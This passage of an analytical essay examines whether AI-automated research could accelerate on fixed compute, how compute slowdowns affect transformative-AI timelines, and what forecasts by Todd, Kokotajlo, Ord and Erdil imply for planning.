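The feedback is then a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Self-reported gains are probably too high, and engineering is only part of research. A METR survey found gains of 1.4× to 2× among technical workers, and even a 2× gain would halve the feedback to 0.28.

Other assumptions give the opposite answer. If the fourfold gain came entirely with the last eight index points, each point was worth 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve 10× a year, which would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, unless research effort has also grown faster than 3× a year. It may well have, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

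In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate of 0.56 is therefore weak evidence that no such acceleration had begun, and it provides little information about 2028.

The table compares two very different outcomes, one using the paper's 9% per index point and the other using an assumed 20%, which gives a feedback of 1.3. Both assume that hardware and staff stop growing, that algorithmic efficiency initially doubles in 7.6 months (3× a year), and that doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress.

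| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | 9% per index point | 20% per index point |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| Second | 10 months | 6.2 months |
| Third | 14 months | 5.0 months |
| Fourth | 19 months | 4.1 months |
| Fifth | 25 months | 3.3 months |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 6.3 years | 2.2 years |

At 9%, each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. At 20%, each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the one before, so a thousandfold gain would take just under three years. Taken literally, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 40 months, so the feedback must weaken before then.

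A slower hardware path matters in quite different ways on the two sides of the threshold. Below it, AI only amplifies the growth that comes from more people and chips. With a feedback of 0.56, the amplification is eventually

1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

If all these inputs grow half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast too, exactly as they would without AI researchers. Above the threshold, algorithmic progress keeps accelerating on the chips a company already has, and slow hardware growth matters only if a shortage of chips weakens the feedback.

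The AI Futures Model focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In 38% of its simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last once AI has fully automated research. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the last. With median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

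These odds are compatible with a feedback of 0.56, because that figure is for AI that helps human researchers, while the simulations are of AI that has replaced them. But the settings for research taste are based on rough judgments, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less to predict how fast takeoff will be than when it will happen.

### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold while compute stayed the same, most of them might end up waiting for experiments. How much this would limit progress depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists often describe this with the formula

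research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where labour and compute both start at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how well one can replace the other. When it is negative, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers there are:

- At ρ = −0.5, unlimited labour makes research effort at most 4 times as large.
- At ρ = −0.2, the limit is 32 times.
- As ρ approaches 0, the limit disappears, and a hundredfold increase in labour gives a tenfold increase in effort.

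Small differences in ρ therefore determine whether a software-only explosion stops almost immediately or goes very far. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other from how AI companies responded to changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. They also note that nobody knows whether larger training runs require larger experiments. If they do, a fixed stock of chips supports fewer useful experiments with each generation of models. If small experiments remain informative, better algorithms allow more of them on the same chips.

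Davidson replied to the compute objection in 2025 by arguing that very capable AI researchers could get more out of the same chips, for example by testing ideas at a smaller scale and designing experiments more carefully. Past data on human researchers would then understate how far labour can replace compute. This is a good reason to distrust a low limit on that substitution, but it assumes that the AI already has the judgment needed to run experiments this way.

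The AI Futures Model treats coding and research judgment differently for this reason. In the model, ten times as much experimental compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times as much coding labour only doubles it, and no amount of coding labour can raise it more than 15-fold. Better research judgment avoids this limit because it makes every experiment more valuable. A chip shortage could therefore slow the takeoff a great deal if AI became a superb programmer but its research judgment stayed mediocre.

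AIs that do research also need chips to run on. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that a company can't run millions of AI researchers on its training cluster while also training their successor on it. It roughly guesses that a lab uses 60% of its compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. In AI 2027, a leading company runs about a million copies of its AI on 6% of its compute, mostly on chips specialised for the purpose, and uses another 35% for experiments. If the copies need that little compute, running them is a smaller problem than finding enough compute for their experiments.

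Better algorithms may also need more compute to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the equation

capability = min(algorithms, training compute) × training compute

Once algorithms get ahead of training compute in this equation, improving them further has no effect until the company gets more chips. But developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs mainly because they expected large runs. If hardware stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds, and nobody knows yet how well that search would go.

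AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency would only double. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares current AI research agents to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. Such a robot can speed up the harvest at first but help little later.

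For the next few years, a temporary burst of software progress seems more likely than a long explosion on fixed hardware, mainly because AI is best at tasks with quick, checkable results and because experiments have to share a limited supply of chips. But the estimates are uncertain enough that a long explosion is still quite possible, and a company with several times today's compute could make a lot of progress during a temporary burst.

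### Revenue that buys more chips

More capable AI can also relieve the chip shortage by earning money. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include a company that spends its income on compute. If y is the growth in the company's budget per index point, and compute makes up two-thirds of its research spending, their formula becomes

total feedback = 0.56 + 6.5 × y + 6.5 × ⅔ × y

The second term covers extra training compute, and the third covers extra chips for experiments and AI researchers. The total passes 1 if each index point raises the budget by about 4%. Leading AI companies' revenue has grown about 3× a year while the index has risen by about 15 points a year, which works out at 7% per point:

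ln 3 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.07, and 0.56 + 10.8 × 0.07 ≈ 1.3

On these figures, a single AI company could already be in a self-sustaining acceleration, even though improvements in its algorithms alone would not produce one. The result is fragile, because much of the revenue growth came from selling existing abilities to new customers, and companies have also relied on investors' money. It also assumes that a company can buy more chips without pushing up their price, which the leading labs cannot all do at once.

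The effect on the world economy is still tiny. Executives surveyed in 2026 expected AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8% over three years, or about 0.02% per index point. With that figure, the total feedback stays at 0.56. This weaker feedback is what matters once AI spending can no longer grow faster than the economy.

### GATE's $25 trillion

In *GATE* (2025), investment buys effective compute, compute automates work, and the resulting output pays for more investment. When AI can replace much of human labour, the benefits are so large that the optimal choice in the model is to invest $25 trillion at once. That is about 25 times what the largest companies are spending in 2026, and roughly a fifth of world output.

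Epoch AI called this prediction dubious a few months after releasing GATE, because investors facing such uncertain returns will expand in steps. The model also barely represents the delays that arise when one thing must be built before another, such as a chip factory before the data centre can be filled with its chips.

Chip factory capacity alone would rule out spending $25 trillion on data centres. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for 500 GW. The lithography machines in use in 2026 could supply chips for only about 79 GW a year, even if they made nothing else, so they would need more than six years to supply 500 GW. Most of the money would raise prices instead.

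Investors could still be spending too little. If AI automated a large part of the economy, the higher spending would pay off, and the high case for compute in the 2030s would be too low. With its median settings, GATE projects AGI in 2034. The model can help forecasters judge how strongly investment might respond to successful automation, but its recommended spending for today is not a forecast of what anyone will spend.

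### AI that helps to build hardware

AI could also make chips better and factories quicker to build. Davidson's model includes the first effect, since AI automates chip research as well as software research. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he forecasts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It then becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

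AI 2027 expects much less from chip research in the short run. It projects that automated design will raise average chip efficiency to 2.4 times that of the H100 by 2027, compared with 2.2 times on the normal trend. Most of the gain comes from chips specialised for running models. The forecast assumes that companies will assign most of their AI researchers to other work, which makes sense if software improvements bring benefits within weeks.

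Epoch AI thinks robots could speed up construction and AI could improve the design of large projects, though it calls this very speculative. If automation halved the three to five years a new chip factory takes to reach mass production, one ordered on the first day of a takeoff would still need at least a year and a half. A one-year takeoff would therefore have to rely on chips already in use, new chip designs made in existing factories, and wafers diverted from other products. Gas engines and other small power plants could help sooner than new chip factories.

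A five-year takeoff would leave time to build new factories. A slow takeoff might therefore speed up, because AI could end the chip shortage that was holding it back. The AI Futures Model omits this effect, so Eli Lifland, another of its developers, adjusts its results. With his settings, the model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of fully automated coding. He raises this to 60%, largely because AI could by then be improving chips, producing hardware and automating the wider economy. He raises the chance of a takeoff in less than a year only from 26% to 30%.

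## Judging the claim that transformative AI comes by about 2030 or much later

Nobody knows how much more computing power AI needs before it can automate research or transform the economy. Several forecasters have argued that this uncertainty, together with the coming slowdown in compute, makes the next few years unusually important. In their view, transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will either arrive by about 2030 or probably take much longer. The argument has four steps:

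1. AI becomes more capable mainly because developers use more compute.
2. Until about 2030, compute grows unusually fast, partly from one-off gains.
3. After that, compute grows much more slowly.
4. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the chance that it arrives in any one year is lower than before.

The conclusion is about individual years. Even if transformative AI is less likely to arrive in 2034 than in 2028, it could still be more likely to arrive in the 2030s than in the rest of the 2020s, because the 2030s contain more years.

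### From Aschenbrenner to Ord

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in June 2024, in an addendum to the *From GPT-4 to AGI* section of *Situational Awareness*. He had once thought it unreasonable to single out this decade for AGI, but changed his mind after deciding that forecasters should be uncertain about how much effective compute AGI needs rather than directly about the year. If AGI is an unknown number of tenfold increases in effective compute away, it is most likely to arrive while those increases are coming fastest. He expected about five in the four years to 2027 and over ten in the 2020s. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in ordinary computer chips, brought only 1–1.5 per decade even at its best.

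He expected all the main sources of growth to weaken. Companies might build a computing cluster for $100 billion or even $1 trillion by 2030, but after that their budgets could grow only about as fast as the economy. Designers could specialise chips for AI only once. Algorithms would improve more slowly once most of the best technical talent worked on AI, although he considered this the hardest part to predict. He concluded that the most likely single year for AGI was late in this decade, and that a "slow slog" would follow if it had not come by the early 2030s.

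Vladimir Nesov's 2025 version is narrower because it covers only the raw compute for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Nesov expected the growth of the largest training systems to slow from about 3.55× a year to 1.4×. He inferred that if AI had not crossed a transformative threshold before the slowdown, it would be less likely to do so in any given year afterward.

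Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, adds the supply of researchers as a limit on AI progress. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and no field can keep hiring at that rate for long. Todd expects compute and research staff to start hitting limits between 2028 and 2032. He thinks AI chips already take about half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, which would leave room for only one more doubling. That estimate is twice the share that TSMC's revenue suggests. After the doubling, chip production might grow 20% a year and chip efficiency 30%, so compute would grow about 50% a year.

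The philosopher Toby Ord also expects scaling to slow, but he is much less sure that the years around 2030 are decisive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), his median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks it has about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Aschenbrenner means AI that can fully do the job of an AI researcher. Ord's higher bar is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Aschenbrenner expects AI that meets his definition to lead soon to something like Ord's. But a forecaster who expects a slow takeoff could accept an early date for Aschenbrenner's kind of AI and a late date for Ord's.

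### Turning compute growth into a yearly chance

A simple calculation shows how much a slowdown could matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks that transformative AI needs somewhere between 1 and 100 million times the compute of today's largest training systems, and considers each tenfold step in that range equally likely to be the decisive one. The range covers eight powers of ten, so each has a one-in-eight chance. The chance for a year is then the number of powers of ten that developers cross in that year, divided by eight:

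yearly chance = log₁₀(yearly growth in compute) ÷ 8

before the slowdown: log₁₀(3.55) ÷ 8 = 0.55 ÷ 8 ≈ 6.9%

after the slowdown: log₁₀(1.4) ÷ 8 = 0.15 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.8%

These are the chances as seen from today. A forecaster who reached 2031 without transformative AI would know that the powers of ten already crossed were not enough. If compute had grown 3.55× a year from 2027 to 2030, developers would have crossed 2.2 powers of ten, and 5.8 would remain. The chance for 2031 would then be 0.146 ÷ 5.8, or 2.5%.

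The choice of eight powers is arbitrary, and it determines how high these chances are. With sixteen powers, both would halve, but the 73% fall would stay the same because it depends only on the two growth rates. The calculation is therefore much better evidence of how far the yearly chance falls than of how high it is.

Better algorithms also bring AI closer to the threshold. If they improve 3× a year, the rate Todd uses, they add 0.48 powers of ten to effective compute each year. The range in the table is still eight powers of ten, but it is now measured in effective compute.

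| Assumption | Powers of ten per year before | After | Yearly chance before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 0.55 | 0.15 | 6.9% | 1.8% | 73% |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year regardless of compute | 1.03 | 0.62 | 12.8% | 7.8% | 39% |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 1.03 | 0.27 | 12.8% | 3.4% | 73% |

The argument thus depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows too. If it doesn't, any given year after growth in computing power slows is still more than half as likely to bring transformative AI as a year before. A drop that small would hardly justify the phrase "by 2030 or much later".

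The slowdown will probably be gradual as well. If compute followed the middle case for the world's stock, the yearly chance of transformative AI, based on compute alone, would fall from 4.8% in 2027 to 2.7% in 2030, 2.0% in 2035 and 1.7% in 2040. The total chance would be 14% for 2027 to 2030 and 20% for 2031 to 2040. On this path, most of the slowdown happens before 2030, so that year is not much of a turning point.

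### How far capability depends on compute

The record supports the first step of the argument. According to 80,000 Hours, each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady gain on many kinds of test. But the returns are poor by one measure. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord pointed out that developers need about a million times more compute to halve a model's remaining error. If training compute grew only as fast as the world's stock in the middle case, about 530-fold from 2026 to 2040, the error would fall by just 27%:

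1 − 0.5^(log₁₀ 530 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.27

Ord's relation between compute and error makes future scaling look worse than past scaling suggests. Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of about 100,000 between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he compares the improvement to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. By Ord's relation, that much growth reduces error by only 44%. Small reductions in error have evidently brought large gains in ability, and nobody knows how small a reduction would be enough for transformative AI.

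It is less certain how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, but the need for experiments suggests that it would slow considerably if compute growth slowed, though perhaps not in proportion. The limit on hiring would also slow algorithmic progress, because there would be fewer new researchers, even if experiments needed no chips.

Todd's own estimates cover both possibilities. He thinks that if compute growth fell to 50% a year, two years of progress would take three to five years. If the growth of the research workforce also slowed sharply, it would take five to seven. With compute growing 4× a year before the slowdown and algorithms 3×, his figures for the deep learning era, the arithmetic is:

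algorithms keep their pace: 2 × ln 12 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 3.3 years

algorithms slow as much as compute: 2 × ln 4 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 6.8 years

The first estimate therefore assumes that algorithms carry on almost unaffected. Only the second comes close to the full fall in the yearly chance.

Algorithmic improvements that save compute on one kind of task or dataset may also stop helping in much larger training runs. If gains of only 1.5× a year carried over from one scale to the next, the yearly chance would fall by 56%, even if algorithmic progress did not depend on compute at all. Realistically, the fall would probably be between 50% and 75%.

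### If compute is not what is missing

Transformative AI may need something that more chips don't provide. Developers can train AI on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers quickly. Most jobs also involve vague goals, long projects and knowledge of a particular workplace. Todd considers this the strongest case against AGI by 2030. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's output still less than doubles:

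1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8

In Ord's example, an AI could learn to prove theorems by trial and error, but to learn to run a profitable café that way, it would first have to run a great many unprofitable ones. Some experience also takes time to collect, however many chips a company owns.

This objection weakens both halves of the claim. It makes arrival by 2030 less likely, because fast growth in compute would not remove the obstacle. It also makes the fall afterwards smaller, because slower growth in compute would not make the obstacle any harder to overcome. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that compute is what AI lacks. If it is not, the forecaster expects new ideas or practical experience to bring transformative AI with a steady chance of 3% a year. The combined chance then falls from 4.9% to 2.4%, or by half:

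before: (6.9% + 3%) ÷ 2 ≈ 4.9%

after: (1.8% + 3%) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.4%

But Todd cites METR's finding that AI improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy tasks in its suite, though it started from a lower level on the messier ones. AI can also grade work that a computer cannot check exactly, since it is often easier to recognise a good plan than to write one. Such grading needs a lot of compute, so a lack of compute may still limit progress on some of this work.

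### What could postpone the fall

Rising revenue is the most promising way to keep compute growing. The leading AI developers now earn about $100 billion a year, according to 80,000 Hours. Their revenue grew 3× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and 5.5× so far in 2026. If it grew only 3× a year, by mid-2029 it would pass the $2.2 trillion that the analysts' consensus for 2030 requires. At 5.5× a year, it would reach $10 trillion in under three years.

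However, Todd thinks that AI earning $10 trillion would probably be close to doing most remote work. If so, enough revenue to keep compute growing at its old rate would come mostly in futures where transformative AI had already arrived or was about to. The chance of it arriving in 2034 matters only in the other futures, and in many of those AI will have earned less than its developers hoped.

AI could also earn several trillion dollars in revenue as a very useful tool without transforming the world, but this would soften the slowdown in compute only a little. The high case for compute describes roughly this outcome. In that case, the stock of compute grows 1.6× a year from 2030 to 2035, compared with 1.5× in the middle case, and the yearly chance of transformative AI, based on compute alone, is 2.6% instead of 2.2%.

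New methods could matter more, as reasoning models did when the returns from pretraining seemed to be falling in 2024. Todd counts a new source of progress every one or two years and a more fundamental advance about every ten. He expects at least one more by 2030. A method that used compute a hundred times more efficiently would have the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute, and it might come in a year when hardware hardly grew.

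Researchers may find such methods less often once compute and staff grow slowly, and Todd expects new sources of progress to keep appearing only while both keep rising. Reinforcement learning now takes most of the training compute, so its one-off gain is largely used up. New methods are a good reason to expect surprises in the 2030s, but not a sufficient reason to assume that progress will continue at its present pace.

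Progress probably lags compute by two or three years, so the fall will also come later than the slowdown in chip purchases. "By about 2030" should therefore include the early 2030s.

The largest exception would be AI that could keep speeding up its own research on a fixed supply of chips. But AI would first have to become good enough at research to do this, and slower compute growth makes that less likely in any given year.

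### What a forecaster would learn by 2030

If transformative AI has not arrived by 2030, that will be evidence that it is harder to build than some forecasters believed. To see how strong this evidence is, suppose transformative AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, each tenfold increase in compute has a 40% chance of being enough, given that the earlier ones were not. If it is hard, the chance is 5%.

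From 2027 to 2030, compute grows 3.55× a year and crosses 2.2 powers of ten. The chance that AI has still not arrived is 0.6^2.2, or 33%, if it is easy and 0.95^2.2, or 89%, if it is hard. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is easy falls from 50% to 27%:

0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.89) ≈ 0.27

At the old growth rate, the average chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year would have started at 14%. Slower growth alone would reduce that to 4%, and four years without its arrival reduce it further, to about 2.5%.

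Even a low annual chance of transformative AI does not guarantee a long wait. At 2.5% a year, it would have a 22% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance within 27. At 8% a year, which is plausible if algorithms keep improving quickly, the chance within ten years would be 57%.

A forecaster in 2030 would also have much better evidence than the absence of transformative AI. If AI could finish most month-long projects but not year-long ones, the threshold would probably be close, and slow growth might be enough to cross it. If AI were superhuman at mathematics but could not complete an ordinary office project, the obstacle would probably be something other than compute. The calculation above treats these two outcomes alike, so it exaggerates how pessimistic a forecaster should become in the first case and may understate it in the second.

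### The case for several decades

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, expects a longer wait. Forethought gives 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. In the podcast conversation *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), he and Besiroglu start from the major abilities AI has gained so far: first playing complex games such as Go, then using language, and more recently reasoning, writing code and doing mathematics. Such an ability has appeared about once every three years, or once per thousandfold increase in compute. At that rate, the date of full automation depends on how many more such abilities AI needs.

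The two rates agree only if "compute" includes gains from better algorithms. Training compute alone has grown 4–5× a year, and at that rate it takes more than four years to grow 1,000-fold. With algorithmic gains included, the same increase takes about three years.

Suppose AI needs three more abilities of this size, which together require nine powers of ten more effective compute than at the end of 2026. If present growth continued, AI would have them in 2035. If compute growth slowed after 2030 but algorithmic progress did not, AI would have them by about the end of 2038. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, it would take until about the end of 2048. The last date is close to Erdil's median, though nothing shows that he arrived at it this way.

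Three is only a guess, because people tend to notice a missing ability only after AI has mastered the previous one. Someone in 2018 might have considered fluent language the last major obstacle. In some respects, AI has also gained abilities faster than Erdil's side expected, and Forethought reports that his forecast has moved earlier since 2023. Still, his view avoids a weakness of the 2030 argument, which is that five years of fast growth look decisive only to someone who already thinks the threshold is probably within a few powers of ten.

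### What current forecasts imply

Some forecasters give enough detail to calculate how their yearly chance of transformative AI changes over time. Todd gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which transformative AI arrives within the next few years, and 30% to a medium one, in which it arrives before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything later, including a wait of decades. In early 2025 he had only a short and a long scenario and gave them about equal odds.

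Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects compute growth to slow gradually, published a probability distribution for when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year is 2028, his median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050.

The last column of the table shows the average chance per year that transformative AI arrives, if it has not arrived before the period begins. Todd's fast scenario is assumed to end in 2029 because he expects progress to start slowing if transformative AI has not arrived by then.

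| Forecast | Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Yearly chance if not there yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd (80,000 Hours) | October 2026 to 2029 | 40% | 15% |
| | 2030 to 2035 | 30% | 11% |
| Kokotajlo (Forethought) | March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 11% |
| | January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 15% |
| | January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 10% |
| Ord (Forethought) | March 2026 to early 2029 | 10% | 3% |
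| | Early 2029 to early 2031 | 10% | 6% |
| | Early 2031 to 2038 | 30% | 6% |
| | 2038 to 2126 | 40% | 2% |

None of these forecasts has the yearly chance falling by nearly three-quarters around 2030. Kokotajlo's rises until the early 2030s and then falls by about a third. Ord's does not fall before 2038. Todd's falls by about a quarter, or not at all if his fast scenario includes 2030. This is surprising because he argues in his article that the yearly chance "decreases substantially" if AI that can contribute to AI research has not appeared by 2028–2032. He warns that his odds can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, so they may be too rough to reflect the argument.

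The forecasters could be right to expect a smaller fall. By 2030, AI may be so close to the threshold that even slow growth is enough to reach it, and AI may be doing much of the research. Either would raise the chance of transformative AI in the early 2030s. The slowdown would then matter mainly if AI was still far from the threshold, and it would produce a long tail of late dates more than a sudden drop after 2030. All three forecasts have such a tail, with 24% to 50% of the probability after the mid-to-late 2030s.

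Forecasts also change more from year to year than the slowdown argument can explain. According to Forethought, timelines in surveys of thousands of AI researchers shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. The average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Such large revisions are a reason to give little weight to the exact year in any of these forecasts.

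### Planning with an uncertain date

Planners can reasonably give the next five or six years more attention than any later period of the same length, because compute is growing fastest now and governments and companies have had the least time to prepare. Ord therefore recommends that governments, universities and civil society prepare more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify. He gives AGI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, which is high enough to justify this preparation even for someone who expects AGI after 2030.

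Preparing only for those years would be a mistake. Suppose a project takes five years and is worthless if transformative AI arrives first. On Ord's forecast, it has an 80% chance of finishing in time, so it is worth starting if, once finished, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project with immediate benefits. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance is at most about 50%, so it would have to do at least about twice as much good. Training researchers or building an institution can easily do that much good, because the benefits grow over many years.

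A planner also should not relax if 2030 passes without transformative AI. In all three forecasts, the chance of it arriving in each of the next few years would still be between 6% and 15%, far higher than most governments would accept for a disaster they had not prepared for. By then, the planner should know whether compute growth had slowed and whether algorithmic progress had slowed with it. If both had slowed, the case for long projects would be much stronger. If only compute growth had, the yearly chance might have fallen by less than half, and preparations for an early arrival should continue.

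Plans for a late arrival also need to allow for changes in industry and politics. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies might lead the field, export controls might have helped China build its own chip industry, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI policy. A plan that depends on today's leading companies or the current American government is therefore useful mainly if transformative AI comes soon.
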